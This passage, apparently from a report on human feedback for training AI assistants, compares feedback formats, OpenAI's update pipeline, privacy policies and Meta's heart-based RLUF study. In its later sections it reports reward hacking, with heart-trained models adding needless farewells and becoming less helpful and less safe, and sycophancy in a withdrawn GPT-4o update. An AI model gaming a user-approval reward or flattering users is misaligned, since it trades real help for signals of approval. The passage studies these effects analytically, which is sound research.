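|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

To use the strength of a choice, the researchers multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

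loss = −m · log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

This weighting has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. If the chosen response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. With the weighting, choices did almost as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses everything the annotators recorded. But their annotators had already rated both responses on five scales before choosing, so their choices may have been more careful than a quick A-or-B click.

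Combining ratings and choices worked better than either alone. One reason is that a five-point scale is coarse. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

### Rankings of more than two answers

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI split its contractors' rankings into pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested whether a model learns more when the ranking stays whole. They extended DPO with formulas for choosing from larger sets. The simpler formula generalizes Bradley–Terry:

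P(A is best in the set) = e^r(A) / Σ e^r(y)

The sum runs over every response y in the set. If ironing, a hot wash and bleach have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a person picks ironing 67% of the time, the hot wash 24% and bleach 9%. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of each successive choice among the remaining responses. With ironing removed, the hot wash beats bleach 73% of the time, so the full order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. A second formula, Mallows-RMJ, uses only each response's position in the order, and each step down multiplies the probability of being chosen by the same fraction.

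Tang and Feng trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the second formula and varied the feedback. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and its adjusted version corrects for length. Arena-Hard uses difficult technical prompts. All figures are win rates in per cent:

| Feedback | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
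| Better of two | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Best of three | 50.5 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Top two of five, in order | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| Top three of five, in order | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Full order of five | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Picking the top two helped a little, and ordering the rest had no clear benefit. Tang and Feng suggest that lower-ranked answers are harder to tell apart, so ranking them adds noise. However, all these rankings came from a reward model, so the experiment can't show how well people would rank five long answers, or how long it would take them.

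The formula mattered more than the amount of feedback. Ordinary DPO on pairs scored 40.2% on the unadjusted test, while the second formula, also on pairs, scored 48.7%. Much of this gain seems to come from longer answers, since the adjusted score fell from 41.2% to 39.3%. Even the model trained on the top two beat DPO's adjusted score by less than one point.

When Tang and Feng split the top-two rankings into all the implied pairs and trained DPO on them, the adjusted score fell to 33.0%. Training on the same rankings with the simpler choice formula gave 40.1%. Splitting a ranking may lower the score because it counts overlapping pairs as separate evidence.

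### Marking the faulty passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, come closest to comparing two kinds of feedback at equal cost. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a paragraph, using supplied passages. For one kind of feedback, workers compared four answers to each question, which makes six pairs. For the other, workers from the same group marked the faults in a single answer and corrected it. Both kinds took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. The researchers trained reward models on about 2,800 questions for each kind.

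Workers marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant or repetitive passages, unsupported facts and missing information. A separate reward model learned to detect each kind. The relevance model scored every clause, the factual model every sentence and the completeness model the whole answer. The policy's reward was the weighted sum of these scores, minus the usual KL penalty.

In the candle-wax answer, the factual model would give "scrape off what you can" +0.5 and "press it with an iron on its highest setting" −0.5. If the answer got only one score, identifying the faulty sentence in training would require comparing many different answers.

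The reward model trained on whole-answer preferences predicted 57.2% of the workers' choices, not much better than guessing. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons on its narrower question. Workers also agreed with one another more when they marked specific faults than when they compared whole answers.

For the same amount of workers' time, the policy trained on marked faults made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5% and tied in the rest. The improvement in overall quality was less certain. Workers preferred its answers in 61 of 200 cases and the other policy's in 49, a gap that could easily be chance.

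Separate scores also require the developer to decide how much each fault matters. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter and had more factual errors. When they removed the relevance reward, answers grew by about 76% because the model copied from the passages. With a thumb, the user makes this trade-off, and their priorities may differ from the developer's.

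Another experiment isolates the benefit of knowing where a fault is. The researchers trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector in place of human judges. One version got a single reward for the whole text, while the other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the second version got no extra information about the quality of the whole text. Its average toxicity, measured on the worst of four responses, was 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single-reward version and 0.192 for the original model. The same detector also graded the results, so a person might find both improvements somewhat smaller.

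### Comments that change the answer

A comment can name a fault that no developer thought to put on a form, but a loss function needs a number or a target text. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, turn comments into target texts. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A model writes a summary of a post.
2. An annotator describes its most important shortcoming in ordinary words.
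3. A language model receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revised summaries.
4. The same model answers a yes-or-no question about each revision, such as whether it incorporates the feedback. The program averages the probability of "yes" over five wordings of the question and keeps the revision with the highest average.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write that revision from the post alone.

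The fourth step turns a comment into a criterion that a program can check. For the melted tablecloth, the criterion might be "Does the new answer account for polyester?" The last step leaves out the comment, so the model has to learn to handle the problem without a reminder.

For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator commented on a summary, chose between two others and wrote an ideal summary. Other people then compared each trained model's summaries with the annotators' own. The model fine-tuned on revised summaries won 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it was fine-tuned on the annotators' ideal summaries and 27.3% when it was fine-tuned on the original, uncorrected ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over ideal summaries is uncertain. If the lead is real, this may be because the revisions were closer to what GPT-3 already tended to write and therefore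 easier to imitate.

Only part of the improvement came from the comments. People preferred the revision to the original summary 59.4% of the time when the model was told only to improve the summary, and 63.9% of the time when it was given the comment. Choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%, but even those revisions dealt with the comment's main point only 57.4% of the time. The method also needed a large model. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest removed exactly those words 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. Current models are much better at following such instructions, so comments should be easier to use now.

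The annotators' choices between summaries were at least as useful as their comments. When a reward model trained on the choices picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model, the results beat those of all the fine-tuned models, although this meant generating 64 summaries for every one delivered. Picking the best of 64 from the model trained on revisions won 50.8% of the time against the annotators' own summaries, so the comments and the choices must have taught different things.

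Comments helped less when the model learned to write them. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to give an annotator's reasons before choosing a response, and another to give only the choice. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second 90.0. The annotators wrote their reasons without a set format and the dataset was small, so better-organized reasons might help more.

### Several kinds of feedback in one chatbot

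In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues collected several kinds of feedback in the same conversations. Crowdworkers asked internet-connected chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. After every response, they said whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they described the problem, picked its cause and corrected it by writing a better search query, marking the useful part of the search results or rewriting the response.

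The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. New conversations with crowdworkers gave these percentages of good responses:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Rewritten responses | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to each step, including searches | 42.0 | 56.7 |
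| Binary verdicts, used to choose among finished responses | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Binary verdicts, used to guide each token | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Verdicts that guide each token, plus corrections to each step | 47.0 | 59.1 |

In the rows that guide each token, the model has a second output that estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good response. The program combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability. On both chatbots, this produced a larger improvement than using the same verdicts to choose among finished responses.

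Rewritten responses improved BlenderBot 2 more than verdicts did, but improved SeeKeR less. Corrections to each step improved both chatbots more than rewritten responses did. The difference was larger for SeeKeR, which has separate steps for searching, picking out information and writing the answer, so a correction can train the step that failed. Comments did worse than corrections, but the training only taught the model to predict the comment's text, whereas Scheurer's method uses the comment to produce a better response.

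Each type of feedback came from the same conversations, but in different amounts. The first round of training data had verdicts on all 38,523 responses but rewrites of only 6,601. Each rewrite therefore seems to have improved the model more than each verdict did, but rewrites also took longer, and the researchers don't report how much longer.

Real users would probably give far less feedback of every kind than the crowdworkers, who had to judge every response as part of their job. If users rated 0.6% of responses, as the Google developers in Nam's study did, the same conversations would yield about 230 ratings. Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that asking for detailed feedback could put people off using the product, and think lightweight or natural free-form feedback might suit the public better.

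### When a plain choice beats a graded one

It seems obvious that "A is much better than B" contains more information than "A is better than B". Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, proved that discarding the strength can nevertheless produce a more accurate ranking. In their model, γ is the difference in quality between A and B, and k is the strength of a person's preference, from 1 up to some maximum:

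P(A preferred with strength k) ∝ e^(φ(γ) + ψ(k))

P(B preferred with strength k) ∝ e^(−φ(γ) + ψ(k))

The function φ increases with the difference in quality, and ψ sets how often people use each strength of preference. Only the direction of the choice depends on γ. In this model, people say "much better" equally often whether the two items are nearly equal or far apart in quality, so the stated strength gives no information about the size of the difference.

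Suppose 60% of people prefer ironing to a hot wash. Whichever they prefer, 50% rate the strength of their preference as 1, 30% as 2 and 20% as 3. A developer could add up the strengths for each option and compare the totals, or just count the votes. With 100 people, adding up the strengths gives the wrong winner about 3.2% of the time, and counting votes about 2.1%. Adding up the strengths would need about 22% more people to be as accurate. It does worse because one person who says "much better" can outweigh two who say "slightly better", even though the strength is unrelated to the difference in quality.

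The theorem assumes that people can't declare a tie, that the developer ranks items by adding up scores, and that there are enough comparisons. With fewer, plain choices may have no advantage. A statistical method fitted to the same model would learn to ignore the strengths, so the theorem shows a problem with adding them up rather than with collecting them.

Xu, Zhang and Wang also tested the idea on film ratings, treating the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison. For each pair of films, they used 70% of the comparisons to predict the preferences in the other 30%, and plain choices predicted them more accurately than graded ones did. But the test measured only how well they predicted which film people preferred, not how strongly people preferred it.

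Wang's annotators did not behave as the theorem assumes. 93.4% of their strong preferences were between responses whose helpfulness scores differed by three or four points, while most slight preferences were between responses that differed by one. The strength of a preference was therefore informative, and weighting by it improved the reward model.

In the theorem, "binary feedback" means choosing between A and B, not rating a single answer with a thumb. The result therefore gives no reason to think that thumbs are better than comparisons.

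### A budget example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the ironing answer or the hot-wash answer is better. A thumb costs 2 cents to collect and process, and a comparison by a trained rater costs $2. Both prices are invented. Half the users who leave a thumb saw the ironing answer, and half saw the hot-wash answer. The ironing answer is better, and 52% of its thumbs are up, compared with 50% for the hot-wash answer. Raters, who see both answers, prefer the ironing answer 60% of the time.

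Now suppose the hot-wash answer also sounds more confident, and that this adds three percentage points to its thumbs-up rate without making it any better. It then gets 53%. The table gives the chance that each method picks the worse answer:

| Budget | Thumbs | Error with unbiased thumbs | Error with biased thumbs | Comparisons | Error with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 500 | 33% | 59% | 5 | 32% |
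| $100 | 5,000 | 8% | 76% | 50 | 8% |
| $1,000 | 50,000 | under 0.01% | 99% | 500 | under 0.01% |

At these prices, unbiased thumbs and comparisons are about equally good value. A hundred noisy verdicts can replace one careful choice, because random errors cancel out. With the bias, spending more makes the result worse, because the thumbs measure the wrong difference more and more precisely. For an average of n independent judgements,

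mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. At $1,000, the random error in the difference between the two thumbs-up rates is about 0.45 percentage points, but the bias is still 3 percentage points.

Comparisons can be biased in the same way as thumbs. If raters also liked the confident tone, and only 45% of them chose ironing, the majority of 500 comparisons would favor the wrong answer about 99% of the time. Comparisons help only when the raters don't share the users' bias, perhaps because they check the facts. In that case, a few comparisons can reveal a problem that no number of extra thumbs would reveal.

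Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to improve an e-commerce translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users. It failed, although the students' judgements of only 800 translations did improve a system. The star ratings covered about 70,000 product titles, or roughly two per title, so errors on any one title had little chance of cancelling out. The same methods worked with simulated ratings, so the researchers blamed the unreliability of the real ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this case as evidence that noise in human feedback can prevent learning completely.

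### Choosing a type of feedback

Thumb ratings make sense when a product has many users who can tell whether an answer worked, and when the developer has an independent way to check for bias. They also suit cases where only the user knows the relevant details, such as the fabric of a tablecloth.

Pairwise choices suit reinforcement learning, especially when people's standards vary or some questions are much harder than others. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how many comparisons a developer needs depends partly on the margin between the answers and how well the comparisons connect them. If raters compare ironing only with the hot wash, and bleach only with vinegar, the developer can't rank all four.

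Ratings are more useful when a developer needs an absolute standard, for example to discard poor examples before SFT. NVIDIA's helpfulness scale runs from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and a reward model trained on these ratings typically gives scores in the same range. The scores from NVIDIA's best comparison-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and could be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Ratings work best when each person rates enough answers for the developer to correct for how strict that person is.

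Ranking is worthwhile when people have already read several answers, though asking for the top two may be enough. Marking passages is useful for long answers that mix good and bad parts, provided the developer can define the faults in advance. Defining them takes work for every new kind of task, and scoring each sentence takes more computing.

Comments and corrections are most useful when the developer doesn't yet know what is going wrong. Turning a comment into a better answer or a test takes a capable model, while a correction takes a person who can write the better answer. Writing a full answer for Wu's task took about 15 minutes, according to an earlier project, compared with six minutes to mark the faults in one answer or to compare four answers.

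## What happens to users' clicks in a deployed assistant

When a user presses thumbs-down because the assistant's advice to iron candle wax out of a tablecloth melted the cloth, the model doesn't learn from the click immediately. Its parameters stay fixed until the company trains and releases a new version, so the next person who asks about candle wax may well get the same advice. The click can affect the next version if the company counts it along with thousands of others, or if somebody reads the conversation it came from.

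### From a thumbs-down to the next version

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the fullest public description of how a company updates an assistant. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in about a year. For each update, it first does supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

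A thumbs-down can be used in reinforcement learning as part of the reward. OpenAI has confirmed using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it didn't disclose how much weight the ratings had in the reward, which can determine which answers the model learns to write.

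Suppose a careful answer to the wax question, which asks about the fabric first, scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for predicted thumbs-up. A confident answer that doesn't ask scores 0.8 and 0.9. The combined reward then depends on the weights:

| Weight on correctness | Weight on thumbs | Careful answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

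The users' clicks are identical in both rows, but training favours the careful answer in the first and the confident one in the second.

After training a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests of its maths, coding and conversation, along with safety checks that can block a launch. Experienced staff also talk to it in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then runs an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses, and patterns of use. A thumbs-down at this stage counts against the version that produced the answer, even if the click never enters a training set.

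Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to interpret in an A/B test than on their own. People who click aren't typical users, but random assignment gives each version a similar mix of people, so much of the bias cancels out when the company compares the versions. Some bias remains if the new version changes who clicks. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with each version, and 1% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. If 0.5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up with the old version and 0.7% do with a friendlier new one, the positive share of ratings rises from 67% to 74%, even though no more users are satisfied.

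People then decide whether to launch the model and how much weight to give the clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted users' positive reactions over some expert testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when an A/B test looks good. It also planned to let some users try a model early and comment on it directly.

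A thumbs-down can also serve as a fault report. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI collected responses that ChatGPT users had reported as untrue, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on them to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts than GPT-3.5. Combining the two makes sense because users notice failures that a test might miss, and the comparisons supply the better response that a thumbs-down lacks.

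A fault report needs some detail. Of the ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in 2023, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but only 29.0% had ever written a comment. Most commenters wanted to improve the system's performance. Of the motives the survey listed, social or ethical concerns were the least common. Only 11.2% of commenters had received any follow-up from OpenAI. By May 2024, ChatGPT was offering a list of categories after a thumbs-down. Choosing a category takes less effort than writing a comment, but it doesn't tell OpenAI exactly what was wrong with the response.

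### Can one click change a model?

A single click has almost no statistical effect. Suppose an A/B test collects 50,000 thumbs for each version, and 80% are positive. One more thumbs-down lowers a version's positive share by 0.0016 percentage points, while the random error in the difference between the versions is about 0.25 points, more than 150 times as large. One click is also a tiny share of the data used in training. Meta's study of heart reactions used 100,000 hearts, so each was 0.001% of the positive examples.

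Clicks affect a reward model when many users give similar feedback. If a thousand people with polyester tablecloths reject answers that recommend a very hot iron, the model can learn to score such answers lower, including ones that no user has seen. One person can't produce that pattern alone or tell whether their click contributed to a later change in the assistant.

A single click can have a larger effect if it leads someone to read the conversation. An engineer might find a fault that affects thousands of people, or a reviewer might write a better answer for the next round of training. None of the three largest assistant developers has published how often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down leads to human review, so users can't estimate the odds.

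### What users share when they click

Companies need permission to use conversations this way, and rating a response often gives them broader permission than the user's settings do. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user turns off a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone". But if a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For example, if that user discusses a rash, then asks about candle wax and gives the wax answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI may also train on the discussion of the rash.

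Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a broader exception. With the "Keep activity" setting off, Google doesn't train on a user's future chats unless the user sends feedback. The feedback includes context, which can contain the last 24 hours of chats, uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained teams review this material, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. For Google's notebook product, *What happens when you send feedback* says these teams also review thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the content attached to them.

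Anthropic uses ordinary chats to improve Claude if the user allows it, and may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that enforce its rules. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company can store the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations.

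| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | If the user allows it |
| What a thumb can share | The entire conversation | Context including the last 24 hours of chats, if "Keep activity" is off | The entire conversation |
| Chats kept out of training | Temporary chats | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |

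These policies establish what the companies may do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not what they actually do. Google and Anthropic could comply with their own rules whether they used the ratings as a training reward, as a source of test cases, or only to fill a chart on a dashboard.

The rules also affect whose feedback the companies receive. By default, OpenAI doesn't use content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces to improve its models. In the Playground, a tool where organizations that build on its models can try them out, members see a thumbs-down button only if the account owner has agreed to share feedback with OpenAI. A reward based on clicks would therefore mostly reflect people using personal accounts and give little weight to the needs of users such as hospitals.

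### Contractors who read real conversations

OpenAI has contractors as well as users judge ChatGPT's replies. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticize the replies. According to internal documents, the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

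The division of labour is much the same as in InstructGPT, but the contractors now get more context. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. A summary that mentioned a polyester tablecloth would let a rater spot the fault in the ironing answer. But users would often rather not show a stranger the details that improve a rating.

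OpenAI's help pages don't explain how it chooses conversations for these contractors, or whether a thumbs-down makes a chat more likely to be chosen.

The privacy objection is that people confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist or a friend, and most probably don't expect anyone to read what they write, as someone who works with the prompts told Cox. OpenAI replied that the contractors don't see usernames and that it tries to remove personal information before they read the prompts, though it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove the information, and Constantin points out that OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers. Even if a filter removed every name and address, a colleague could still recognize an account of a dispute in a small office.

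There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI told its users. It didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it had told them, and pointed to a help page after the article appeared. OpenAI's current page on consumer data is fairly clear that authorized staff and outside service providers may read conversations to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or improve the models, and that users can opt out of the last of these. OpenAI also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. But most users of a chatbot never open its help pages.

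Constantin argues that European law puts the duty to inform users on the company that collects their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies before the company passes data on, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. The case wasn't about chatbots, but by the same reasoning, a company would have to tell users about its contractors even if the contractors couldn't see usernames. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent.

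Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human reviewers, as OpenAI does. Constantin reports that the review covers users who have switched the setting on, and that account identifiers are removed. Google tells Gemini users that reviewers read some chats, judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

### Why Meta chose hearts

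Meta has published far more than its competitors about using clicks as a training reward. Han and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF). It uses as its signal the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message by pressing and holding it.

Meta's researchers chose hearts because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, had an obvious meaning and was associated with longer-term satisfaction, although they admit that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes". Users put hearts on only 0.1% of messages, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million messages. Meta has enough users to do this, but a small company couldn't do it easily.

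The study measured longer-term satisfaction by retention, defined as whether a person was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. It compared retention with people's reactions on their first day, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

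These effects are smaller than they may sound. If 30% of new users normally stayed, 8% higher odds of staying would raise that to 31.6%. A 10-point rise is enormous for a signal that appears on one message in 1,000.

The link is also only a correlation. Cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting users to give more hearts wouldn't improve retention. Retention is an imperfect goal, because people may return to a product out of habit or loneliness.

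### What the heart classifier's scores mean

Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict whether a response would get a heart. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and its label. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the million examples would have had a heart, and a classifier could have been 99.9% accurate by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%.

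This makes the scores much higher than the real probabilities. The correction is easiest with odds, which are the probability of a heart divided by the probability of no heart. The odds were 0.1/0.9 in the training data and are 0.001/0.999 in real traffic, about 111 times lower. If the classifier is accurate on its training mix, and the researchers sampled messages with and without hearts at random, then

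real odds = [score / (1 − score)] / 111

In the training mix, a score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the real odds are 1 to 111 and the real probability is about 0.9%.

| Classifier's score | Chance of a heart in real traffic |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so it doesn't matter when the program only needs to pick the best response to a prompt. It can matter when scores are averaged across prompts. A model that scores 0.5 on two prompts has the same average as one that scores 0.9 and 0.1, but the expected rate of heart clicks is 0.9% for the first and 3.8% for the second.

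When Han and colleagues tested the classifier on newer conversations, it ranked a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true responses from false ones, so they expected it to be useful mainly for tone and style. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to address the problem.

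They were also unsure whether single labels from unrelated conversations could teach a model to compare two responses to the same prompt. To test this, they kept one response from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and labelled it good or bad. The resulting reward model was 3% less accurate than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. As in the KTO experiments, however, the labels came from comparisons, so the test didn't cover the biases in real clicks.

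### Predicting live results

Meta could use the classifier before training any model on hearts. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model, none trained directly to earn hearts, respond to the same 10,000 prompts. They compared the classifier's average score for each version with the change in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

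With only ten models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.80 to 0.99 for the correlation. Even 0.80 is high enough to be useful, because Meta could screen out a version likely to get fewer hearts without exposing any users to it. But the correlation shows only that the classifier predicts hearts well, not whether hearts measure what Meta cares about. Han and colleagues recommend combining the classifier's score with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the score alone mainly captures a positive tone.

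### More hearts, less helpful answers

Predicting hearts is easier than training a model to earn them, since training rewards the model for exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions, and used three reward models. The helpfulness and safety reward models were trained on annotators' comparisons, and the third was trained on users' hearts. Each reward had its own prompts, with the heart reward applied to requests from real users and the safety reward to attempts to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty.

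All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. This was added to the other weights, so hearts made up 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

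| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rates at which users clicked the heart come from the live test. The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts, and the safety prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the violation rates don't measure how often violations occur in ordinary use.

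At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version would have earned about 1,097 and the aggressive one about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, which barely excludes zero. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as if every prompt were independent, but some people give hearts much more readily than others, and one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger, with an interval from 18.7% to 37.4%.

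Han and colleagues report a helpfulness loss of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so adding ten points to every score would reduce the 16% loss to 2%. The 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the aggressive version is more informative. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's 52% of the time.

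A 56–44 preference is tolerable, but it applies to the helpfulness prompts in general, whereas the aggressive version gained fewer than three hearts per 10,000 responses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many users were pleased without pressing anything, which the heart rate doesn't measure. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version. Their summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety is fair for the moderate version's helpfulness, but both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules more often than the baseline did.

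### "Bye! Sending love!"

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where users already gave them most often.

The models trained on hearts also learned to say goodbye. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. These models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the aggressive version answered several turns of gibberish with repeated farewells.

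This is reward hacking, because a farewell is a sign that a conversation went well and does little to make it go well. The hack wasn't very effective. If every added "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would increase the heart rate by only about 2%, a small part of the 28% gain. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, presumably including the warmer tone. Some of those changes may have made conversations more pleasant, and some may have been less obvious hacks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that reading examples and running a sentiment classifier aren't enough to tell exactly what a reward based on users' taste has changed.

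The researchers limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts. The moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, but they didn't see it repeat itself. For future work, they suggest counting the heart score only when a response also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

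## Feedback in what users write next

A heart shows Meta that a user liked a message, but not what they liked about it. The user's next message can be as detailed as a rater's written comment, and users write it without being asked or paid.

### How often users react to an answer

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT models. The users got free access in exchange for sharing their chats.

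| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Attempts with feedback outnumber praise by 21 to 1, and after the fifth turn they make up 83% of what users write. They average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request. But the category is broad enough to include both users who complain and users who add a detail they had forgotten to mention.

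The percentages seem to cover only conversations with at least one follow-up. WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, so if all of them were included, first requests would make up about 39% of the messages instead of 27%. Users who left after one answer wrote no feedback.

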